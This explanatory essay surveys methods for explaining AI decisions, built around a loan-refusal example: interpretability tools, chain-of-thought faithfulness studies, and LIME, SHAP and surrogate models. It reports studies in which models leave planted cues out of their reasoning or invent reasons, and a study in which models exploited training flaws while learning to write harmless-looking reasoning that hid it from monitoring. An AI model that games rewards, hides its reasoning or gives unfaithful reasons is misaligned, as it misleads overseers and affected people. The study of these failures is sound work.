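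To check a graph, an expert must be able to read and change the model's activations. Anthropic can do both for Claude, but an applicant's lawyer cannot. If the lender used a model with published parameters, an independent expert could repeat the analysis, as long as someone had trained a replacement model for it.

### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues found "Spanish" with a newer and quicker method, the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to a vector in one layer would change the scores of all the tokens the model might produce, either next or later in the text. They average this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers for each layer, which converts any vector into a ranked list of words. Once they have these tables, applying the method to a new text takes almost no human labour.

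The lists can include steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They repeated the experiment with 50 questions that required an unstated step. The replacement produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

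These results are good evidence that the words often take part in the model's reasoning. But what the lens describes never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and it covers only concepts that a single token can name. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't pick up. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text wrapped at a set width, it kept the lines to about the right length, so it must have been tracking how long they were. Yet numbers appeared in the lists only when the researchers asked for the length. If the lender's model responded to postcodes in this automatic way, "postcode" might never appear in the lists.

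A list of words is also ambiguous. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues that finding active concepts is not enough, because the same concepts can make up opposite statements. "Late payment" and "refuse" could belong to "refuse because of the late payment" or to "one late payment is no reason to refuse". Even a full statement may be a belief, a goal or only a supposition. In Chalmers's own lending example, an AI system might believe that a certain group is often denied loans, or might have that as its goal.

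People outside Anthropic can at least test the lens on other models. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Descriptions in English

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce sentences instead of lists. Šekrst and Geld explain that the method uses two adapted copies of the language model. The first, called the verbalizer, writes a short English description of a vector of activations. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

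The researchers measure success by comparing the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average vector:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of guessing the average)

The autoencoders for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Each covers a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

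Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures the wrong thing, because a description can identify a vector without correctly explaining what the vector does. Suppose the verbalizer described a vector from the applicant's refusal as "missed instalments; the model is deciding that she is unreliable". The reconstructor might be able to rebuild the vector from the words "missed instalments" alone. The score would then be the same even if the rest of the description, which is the part the applicant wants to know about, were false or missing.

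An experiment by the method's inventors partly supports this criticism. They deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated claims. This suggests that a claim close to the subject helps the reconstruction somewhat even when it is false. Invented details also stayed about equally common throughout training.

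The criticism applies more to the score than to the inventors' practice, since they recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and supported their case studies by other means. In one case, the autoencoder's description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the word with "mouse", calculated how this changed the reconstructed vector, and made the same change inside the model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld propose this kind of test for claims about what a model is doing. A lender could edit "unreliable" to "reliable" and see whether the refusal became an approval. This would take much less work than an attribution graph, but somebody would still have to test each decision.

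### Models built to be easier to read

All these methods try to decode a model after training. Some researchers instead change the training so that there is less to decode. In a weight-sparse transformer, most parameters are exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections. For example, 1,000 units feeding into another 1,000 have a million possible connections, but if 999 in every 1,000 are set to zero, only 1,000 remain, and a researcher has a much better chance of following them. Researchers trace these connections in the model itself, so they don't have to worry that a replacement model is unfaithful to it. But if nobody can tell what the units represent, even a short path through them would not give the applicant a reason.

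In a concept-bottleneck language model, the designers choose a set of named concepts and make the model pass its calculation through units that stand for them. A lender's model, for example, might have to calculate one score for "high debts" and another for "late payment" and decide from those scores alone. Anyone could then follow the last step, from the scores to the decision.

The steps before it would still be opaque, and extra information can leak through the named units. For example, the unit for high debts might come out at 0.83 for applicants from one postcode and 0.79 for applicants from another who have identical debts. The letter would then cite debts when the postcode had made the difference. The lender could prevent this by calculating the debt figure directly from the file, but would then hardly need a language model to make the decision.

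### Finding faults and giving reasons

These methods are already useful to developers. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated users who wrote in English as if they were Russian. According to Šekrst and Geld, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder led the developers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, because the developers could confirm the fault in the data and correct it.

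A lender could use the methods in the same way. If an audit of 10,000 files showed that a postcode feature often pushed the model towards refusing a loan, the lender would have good grounds to retrain or withdraw the model, even if the audit missed other faults. But the lender could not conclude from a clean audit that the model was fair. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important parts of a model's reasoning.

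Unlike a researcher, an applicant needs an account of her own case that she can understand and that includes the facts that mattered. Chalmers draws a similar distinction between interpretability, which is for researchers, and explainability, which is for the people a system affects. None of the methods can yet reliably provide such an account for an opaque model.

There are reasons for optimism. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called their results a lower bound on what such methods could achieve, and by 2026 the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders had made a first reading much less work. Ameisen and colleagues found that replacement models with more features reproduce more of the original model's behaviour, though the gains diminish. What researchers learn from one prompt can apply to others. For example, the feature Claude 3.5 Haiku uses when adding a number ending in 6 to one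 ending in 9 also helps it predict the publication year in an academic citation from the journal's volume number.

A partial explanation may also be enough for some questions. If the applicant asks whether her postcode counted against her, she doesn't need an account of everything else the model did. The lender can change the postcode in the file and run the model again, as it could for the late payment. Interventions on features would be more useful for something that isn't written in the file. If she suspects that the model inferred her ethnicity from her name and that this counted against her, researchers could look for that inference and suppress it while leaving the name in place.

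If the refusal then became an approval, and suppressing unrelated features had no such effect, she would have strong evidence that the inference mattered. If the refusal stood, she would know much less, because the researchers might have missed some of the activity that represented her ethnicity. Gurnee and colleagues found that this can happen when they located unstated concepts with probes and replaced only the part that their lens could not describe. The model's answer still changed in 28% of trials.

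## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A lender that uses a language model can get a reason for a refusal by asking the model instead of studying its activations. The model will produce a clear paragraph about debts and late payments within seconds, but whether that paragraph reports the real cause depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

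A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The lender can request one by adding "think step by step" to its prompt, and companies now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought without that instruction. The model computes "Refuse" or "Approve" from an input that includes the chain of thought, so a sentence in the chain can change the decision.

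If the lender asks "Why did you refuse her?" only after the model has answered, the reply can't have influenced the refusal. The reply may still be right, because attention gives the model access, within the same conversation, to the vectors it computed while reading the file and producing the word "Refuse", and these may contain information about the cause. But training mostly rewards a model for text that resembles what people write or that people rate highly, and a model can produce such text without using this information. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an explanation like this when it wrote that it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59.

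A fluent explanation is not evidence that a model has given its real reasons. Loan refusal letters in its training text probably mention high debts far more often than postcodes, so the model is likely to write about debts whatever the real cause of a refusal was.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a transformer can follow several routes to an answer at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added the two numbers. A written explanation describes one route, step by step, and may leave out the others. The evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models, so it may apply less well to the largest ones.

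Sometimes a reader can see that a model's written reasoning leaves something out. In one example, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the long side as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in the sum without mentioning the change. The written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have obtained 13 in some other way. Most omissions are less obvious, and researchers need experiments to find them.

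### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers plant a cause themselves and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The lender could use an irrelevant sentence, such as "A colleague in the post room would refuse this one", and proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a loan file and save its answer and chain of thought.
2. Add the sentence to the same file and run the model again.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the one the sentence suggests.
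4. Count how often the chain of thought in these cases mentions the colleague.

Suppose the model approves 1,000 files without the sentence but refuses 200 of them when the lender adds it. If the chain of thought mentions the colleague in 60 of those 200 cases, the rate is 30%. In the other 140, the reasoning leaves out a cause of the refusal that the lender knows about because it added the sentence.

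The applicant might be one of the 140. The model's chain of thought for her refusal could include the facts that her debts are 45% of her income and that she has a late payment. Either would look reasonable in a letter. But both were also in her file when the model approved her, so they can't explain why it refused her the second time.

The lender would have to rule out chance, since a model's answer can change between runs even without a cue. It could measure how often this happens by running each version many times. The test also covers only the cues that somebody thought to plant. As Barez and colleagues note, a model that always mentions those cues may still leave out other causes.

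### What the tests have found

Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

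Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the chain of thought instead of the question, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

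Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and similar cues, all of which suggested wrong answers. A written cue changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to check whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and a passing mention did not count. In the second, software searched for phrases that signal acknowledgement and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

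| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
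| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor, although they assessed the same texts. A likely reason is that the phrase search counted every text that named the professor, even those that presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little unless we know how the researchers measured it.

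By Claude Sonnet 4's count, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had almost no linear relationship with its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. The higher score doesn't show that the model had improved, because Young's cues were more explicit and the judge probably used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The model itself may also have changed.

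A reasoning model usually writes its chain of thought separately from its final answer, and an applicant might see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both parts for keywords related to the cue in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both parts in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%.

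The 55.4% probably overstates the problem. Many of the final answers were a single letter and gave no reasons, true or false. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear for other reasons in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long.

Some individual cases are more worrying than the percentage. In one, a question about diabetes and urinary catheters came with a cue pointing to option D. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought gave medical reasons for option B, but its final answer was D, supported by an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the chain of thought. A lender that saved only final answers could end up with invented reasons like this in its letters.

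These studies used models with published parameters. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also tested models whose parameters companies keep private. In trials from December 2025, 11 models given no special instructions mentioned the planted cue in only 20.7% of cases. The rate was 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4, 43.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trials don't cover models these companies have released since.

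Mehta's rates include the trials in which a model ignored the cue, so they don't measure the same thing as Young's, which look much better. Leaving out a cue that had no effect isn't unfaithful. If the model would have refused the applicant anyway, a faithful explanation doesn't need to mention the colleague in the post room.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of the trials that had no special instructions. Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the hints out. This is weak evidence because, as Mehta acknowledges, the question is leading. In another experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, and they reported hints in 150 of 220 questions that contained none.

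In a comparison covering some of the models, that instruction also lowered the share of correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share that followed the misleading cue from 29.5% to 53.2%. The groups may have received questions of different difficulty, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, a lender shouldn't assume that telling a model to disclose everything that influenced it will produce faithful reasons.

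### Does leaving out a cause make the reasons unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless somebody has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful one, which we can apply to the loan file:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters. If we change "one late payment" to "no late payments" in the reasoning and the model still refuses the loan for the same applicant, that step fails.
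- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the reasoning. If the model had settled on a refusal before writing anything, the reasoning fails.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every critical cause, though not every operation.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the proper standards of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second statement seems right, since an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful.

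They worry that people already rely on unverified reasoning. They collected 1,000 papers about chains of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and used GPT-4o to classify them. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 law and finance papers, although the last group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

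An early version of their paper circulated in 2025, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that any readable account of a transformer's computation has to leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits the cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They first ran the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought failed it, then examined the failures in other ways.

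One method was to replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text must have influenced it. In many of the experiments, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains that had failed to mention the cue, and in one experiment it changed for 60% of them.

Another method was to run the model repeatedly and see whether the cue turned up in any of the attempts. If *c* out of *n* chains of thought mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* of them is:

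1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 20 chains mention the colleague in the post room, the chance of finding a mention is 10% with one attempt and 76% with ten. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and a cue about a professor, the chance came close to 90% with 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and more attempts made little difference for less conversational cues, such as a metadata tag.

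Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign of incompleteness. But if each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89%. They reply that chance would produce similar growth for every cue, yet a cue with almost no chance of being mentioned would show almost no growth. In any case, the applicant gets only one letter, so it doesn't help her that another run would have named the real cause.

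Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a cue's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose the model gives "Refuse" a probability of 30% when it reads the original file and its original reasoning. If we add the cue but keep that reasoning, the probability rises to 40%, so the direct effect is 10 percentage points. If we instead keep the original file but insert the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the cue, the probability rises from 30% to 55%, so the indirect effect is 25 points.

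For the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the decision. One weakness of the study is that the model used to judge whether a chain mentioned the cue was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. However, the results of the tests that altered or removed the reasoning held up when Zaman and Srivastava used only chains that contained none of the cue's words.

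A cause can affect a decision indirectly, through the model's written reasoning, without being mentioned there. The colleague's opinion might lead the model to write at length about the late payment and skip the applicant's steady job, and this one-sided text might then produce the refusal. The applicant would read reasoning that did influence the decision and still not learn why she was refused. Explanations can leave out minor causes, but here the missing cause is the only difference between approval and refusal, so the text doesn't explain the refusal, whether we call it incomplete or unfaithful.

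The later version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* acknowledges that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintains that any notable amount of it is dangerous. The two positions are largely compatible. The hint tests show that a cause can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't mention it. The mediation results show that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the cue.

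### When reasoning text is informative

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it fails such tests of faithfulness. Young thinks the results on chains of thought and final answers fit this view, because the chains often contained information that the answers left out.

The argument is most convincing when a model needs the text to reach its answer. Suppose the loan file lists the applicant's twelve debts in different currencies but doesn't give the debt ratio. The model may be unable to convert and add the debts without writing down intermediate results. The lender could test whether the model uses what it writes by changing the written total from 45% of income to 35% and letting the model continue from there. If the refusal became an approval, the model was using the total. But the model could weigh a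 late payment against a steady job without writing anything, so its text about that step deserves less trust.

Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be necessary for difficult tasks and useful for monitoring. They cite work by Baker and colleagues, who found from models' reasoning text that the models were exploiting flaws in their training tasks. When the researchers also rewarded the models for harmless-looking reasoning, the models learned to write it while still exploiting the flaws. A lender that trained its model to write letters that draw no complaints could accidentally cause a similar problem.

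A model that made better decisions wouldn't necessarily give more faithful reasons either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning relied on earlier text that the reasoning didn't present as support for that step. They found only weak or inconsistent links between this kind of unfaithfulness and wrong answers. Even if the lender found that 95% of its model's decisions were correct, it wouldn't know whether the stated reasons had produced them.

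### Predicting a decision, giving a rationale and explaining it

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three achievements that are easy to confuse when language models account for people's choices. Suppose a model studies a human loan officer. If it correctly forecasts 90 of her next 100 decisions, it can predict them. If it writes "She refused because the debts were too high" and readers find this plausible, it has produced a rationale. To show that it has explained her decision, researchers need evidence that high debts actually influenced her. They could get this by giving her files that differ only in the amount of debt.

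A model could do the first two tasks but not the third. It might predict the officer's refusals from postcodes, because the two happen to correlate, and then add whatever reason sounds sensible. Wang therefore asks researchers to state exactly what an account should explain and to rule out a system that only writes good reasons for a decision it already has.

The same distinction is useful for a model's account of its own decisions, though Wang doesn't apply this standard there. The lender could adapt one of Wang's suggested checks by giving the model the refused applicant's file, stating that she was approved, and asking for the reasons. The model might write that she has only one late payment and a steady job. If this is as convincing as its reasons for the refusal, the fact that its reasons are convincing is no evidence of what caused either decision.

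### Checking the reasons against the file

People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but Barez and colleagues argue that we should expect more of a machine. They say that we can check what people say in important matters against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that we may examine a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's mind. A model's rationale may still be useful to the lender, who can check many of its claims against the same kinds of evidence.

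| Claim in the applicant's letter | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "Your debts are 45% of your income." | Recalculate the figure from the file. |
| "You have one late payment." | Look at the credit record. |
| "With a late payment, our limit is 40%." | Read the lender's written policy. |
| "Without the late payment, we would have approved the loan." | Remove it from the file and run the model again, several times if the answers vary. |
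| "These facts are why we refused you." | The file can't settle this. It takes experiments on the model. |

The first three checks don't depend on how the model works, and a clerk could do them in minutes. If all three claims are true, the lender has a justification for the refusal that the applicant can examine and dispute, although her postcode may still have been the cause. If one is false, the justification fails, whatever caused the refusal. Suppose the model counted a loan she had already repaid, and her debts are really 35% of her income. She can point to the error and ask for a new decision without knowing anything about how the model works.

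## Explanations computed after the decision

The lender can also change the applicant's file, run the model again and compare the outputs. Several widely used methods build explanations from comparisons like this. They don't require looking inside the model or asking it for reasons, so they work on any model the lender can run, even one whose parameters another company keeps secret.

The methods are easiest to follow on a simpler model than a language model. Suppose the lender uses an opaque scorer, a neural network that takes a table of facts about an applicant and estimates the risk that she won't repay. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.60. The scorer gives our applicant 0.80 when it has both her debts and her late payment, 0.60 with only the debts, 0.50 with only the late payment and 0.40 with neither. A neural network needs a value for every input, so to leave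 a fact out, the software substitutes values from other applicants and averages the scores.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the opaque model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file.
2. Run the scorer on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
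4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the scores.

As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) set it out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the method looks for the simple model g that minimises:

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features in g.

For simplicity, the copies here leave out one or both of the applicant's two facts. If each omission halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting sum adds about 0.27 for her debts and 0.17 for the late payment. If each omission cuts the weight to a fifth, the figures become 0.28 and 0.18. The scorer is the same in both cases, but the figures differ because they depend on the definition of "close", which somebody has to choose.

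### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the blog of the Bank of England's staff, defines a feature's share as its average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of features. The formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

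The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The number of features is n, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. The fraction weights each term so that the result is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

Two facts can be added in only two orders. If the applicant's debts are added first, they raise her risk score from 0.40 to 0.60, an increase of 0.20. If they are added after the late payment, they raise it from 0.50 to 0.80, an increase of 0.30. Their share is the average, 0.25. The late payment adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The shares add up to 0.40, the difference between her final score of 0.80 and the starting score of 0.40.

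But the two facts on their own add only 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.10 appears only when they occur together, and SHAP has given half of it to each. The applicant, who sees 0.25 and 0.15, never learns that the combination counted against her. A second scorer with no such interaction would give her the same explanation:

| Facts supplied | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
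| Debts only | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Late payment only | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *SHAP value of debts* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *SHAP value of late payment* | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The difference can decide whether she gets a loan. Suppose that one in five of the applicants whose values fill the gaps has a late payment. The first scorer's 0.60 is then the average of 0.80 for the fifth with a late payment and 0.55 for the rest. Someone with her debts and no late payment would therefore score 0.55, and the lender would approve the loan. By the same calculation, the second scorer would give that person 0.61, and the lender would refuse. Two scorers can therefore produce identical SHAP values for her even though, without the late payment, she would have got the loan under one and not the other.

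Computing SHAP values exactly requires a score for every combination of features. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so software often estimates the values from a sample of them.

### Counterfactual explanations and surrogate models

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the case most similar to the applicant's that would get the opposite decision. This requires a measure of similarity. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that whether such a measure can be sensibly defined is contentious.

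Suppose the scorer would approve the applicant if her debts fell by six percentage points, to 39% of her income, or if she had no late payment. The lender tells her about the smaller change, which depends on how it weighs debt against late payments. If it counts one late payment as equal to ten points of debt, it tells her about the debts. If it counts one as equal to four points, it tells her about the late payment. Both explanations are true, but only the first is much use to her, since she can pay off debts and can't undo a late payment. Researchers therefore often restrict the search to changes that a person could make.

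Rudin objects to surrogate models, which are readable imitations of a whole opaque model. To build one, the lender runs the scorer on thousands of files and trains a small decision tree to predict the scorer's decisions instead of actual repayments. The lender then measures fidelity, the share of new files on which the tree and the scorer agree.

A tree can have high overall fidelity to the scorer and still fail to explain many of its refusals. Suppose the scorer refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and the tree agrees with it on 94% of all applicants. The 600 disagreements could include 400 of the refusals. The tree would have approved those applicants, 40% of everyone the scorer refused, so it could not give them a reason for the refusal.

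### Honest disagreements and deliberate deception

The applicant might learn from SHAP that her debts mattered most and from a counterfactual explanation that the late payment made the difference. Both explanations can be correct, because SHAP divides the model's score among the inputs, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. But a lender could choose whichever method gives the reason it prefers. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this freedom matters because the people who give explanations and those who receive them usually have opposing interests.

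Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could disguise a discriminatory classifier so that its explanations would look harmless. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they built and disguised a classifier that decided purely on race or, for the loans, on gender.

In the basic version of the experiment, LIME ranked a harmless feature first instead of race in every test case from the first two datasets, and instead of gender in 91% of the loan cases. The disguise was somewhat less effective against SHAP, working in 84% of cases for the defendants, 100% for the communities and 85% for the loans. Another version succeeded in only 67% to 71% of the cases where Slack and colleagues tried it. The classifiers disguised against SHAP also matched the original biased ones in only 75% to 91%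 of cases, while those disguised against LIME matched them every time.

LIME and SHAP explain a model largely from its scores on artificial cases, and a model that behaves well on those may behave differently on real applicants. Other researchers have since looked for methods that are harder to fool, as in *SHLIME* (2025). But a regulator who receives only the lender's finished explanations can't tell from them whether the lender was honest.

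### What a feature's score cannot tell the applicant

Honest explanations can mislead too, as the two scorers in the table show. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the share it would have got on its own. SHAP has both properties.

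A scorer that uses only debts shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose it gives the applicant a risk of 0.60 and other people 0.40 on average. Completeness then fixes the share attributed to her debts at 0.20, whatever the scorer does for people whose debts are slightly higher or lower than hers. The explanation is therefore the same whether risk rises steadily with debt, so that paying some off would help her, or peaks at 40% and falls from there, so that going from 45% to 42% would increase her risk.

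Bilodeau and colleagues measure how well somebody could use such shares to tell two kinds of model apart, such as those in which more debt raises the risk and those in which it lowers it. They add the lowest rate of correct answers for any model of the first kind to the lowest rate for any model of the second. Random guessing always gives a total of 100%. For example, someone who guesses "raises" 30% of the time is right 30% of the time for the first kind and 70% for the second. They prove that, for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the output of a complete and linear method alone cannot guarantee a higher total.

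A worst case may be rare, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people. Bilodeau and colleagues rely on experiments for that claim, using eight standard datasets on which such methods could also fail on average. They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly on cases that answer it. To find out whether paying off debt would help, the lender can enter 44%, 43%, 42% and so on, and look at the scores.

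Correlated features cause a further problem. Suppose the scorer also has the applicant's monthly repayments, which rise and fall with her debts. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on debts, and another might produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on repayments. A ranking that describes each model correctly must therefore differ between the two. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this to give a short proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This instability matters less to an applicant, who wants to know about the particular model that refused her, than to a lender that retrains its scorer every month and sends out different reasons each time.

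### When the input is a text

A table of facts divides naturally into units that a method can leave out, such as debts or a late payment, but a language model's input is a string of tokens whose effects depend on one another. "Late" means overdue in "one late payment" and dead in "her late husband's pension". Deleting "no" from "no late payments on record" creates a new fact instead of removing one. Other deletions leave broken sentences unlike the model's training data, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles normal files. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the length of the file, and a file of 2,000 tokens has 2^2,000 subsets, or about 10^602.

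Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over the words that could have stood in the same place. A token's attribution score is:

A = log [ P(response | whole prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

Suppose the model answers "Refuse" with a probability of 73% when the file reads "one late payment". From the rest of the file, the model gives "late" a 50% chance of appearing in that position, "missed" 20% and "early" 30%. The probability of a refusal would be 75% with "missed" and 40% with "early". The weighted average is 0.5 × 73% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.3 × 40%, or 63.5%. The score for "late" is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.635, about 0.14. A score of zero would mean the word made no difference to the probability.

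This improves on deletion because each alternative is a possible sentence, weighted by how likely it is. However, the full calculation covers the whole vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 100,000 alternatives for one position. The score can also be low for a fact that mattered. If the file mentions the lateness again further down, the model can predict "late" almost with certainty from the rest of the text. The average is then close to 73% and the score close to zero, even if the late payment was the whole reason for the refusal. Shilpika and colleagues' method concerns the probabilities of texts, and they don't try to describe how the model decides.

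The output is also text, so the lender must decide how much of it to explain. The probability of an entire refusal letter depends on its exact wording, and a word in the file might affect the letter's tone without affecting the decision. Explaining only the word "Refuse" avoids this problem. But if the model has just written "this applicant is a high risk" in its chain of thought, the method may attribute the refusal mostly to that sentence, and the applicant still won't know which facts in her file led the model to write it.

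### A surrogate for medical predictions

Surrogate models avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher writes the texts. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients by drawing random values for 20 risk factors, such as age, blood pressure and smoking. They described each patient in sentences and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from 2023 and 2024, for the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They collected ten answers per patient from each model and fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the risk factors, to the answers.

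The weights differed considerably between models. A higher waist-to-hip ratio is an established risk factor, but its weight was about nine times as large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for GPT-4. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the weight was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A second experiment, on estimates of kidney function, found a more serious problem. Doctors estimate kidney function from age, sex and the level of creatinine in the blood, and an overestimate can make diseased kidneys look healthier than they are. A 2009 equation also used race, raising the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. Medical societies have since abandoned this adjustment as scientifically unfounded. Han and colleagues gave the models simulated patients described as Black or White and fitted an equation of the same form to their estimates. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients,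 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 0.8% higher.

This is good evidence about a general tendency, because the researchers chose the patients' race at random and independently of everything else. The surrogate is much weaker as an explanation of a single prediction. A weighted sum leaves out interactions unless somebody adds them, and the models' answers clustered around certain values while the surrogate's varied smoothly. Han and colleagues also tested their cardiovascular surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a British health database, and found that the surrogates ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard medical formula. That test measured how well the surrogates predict disease, and a surrogate could do that well while still copying the language model poorly.

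### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

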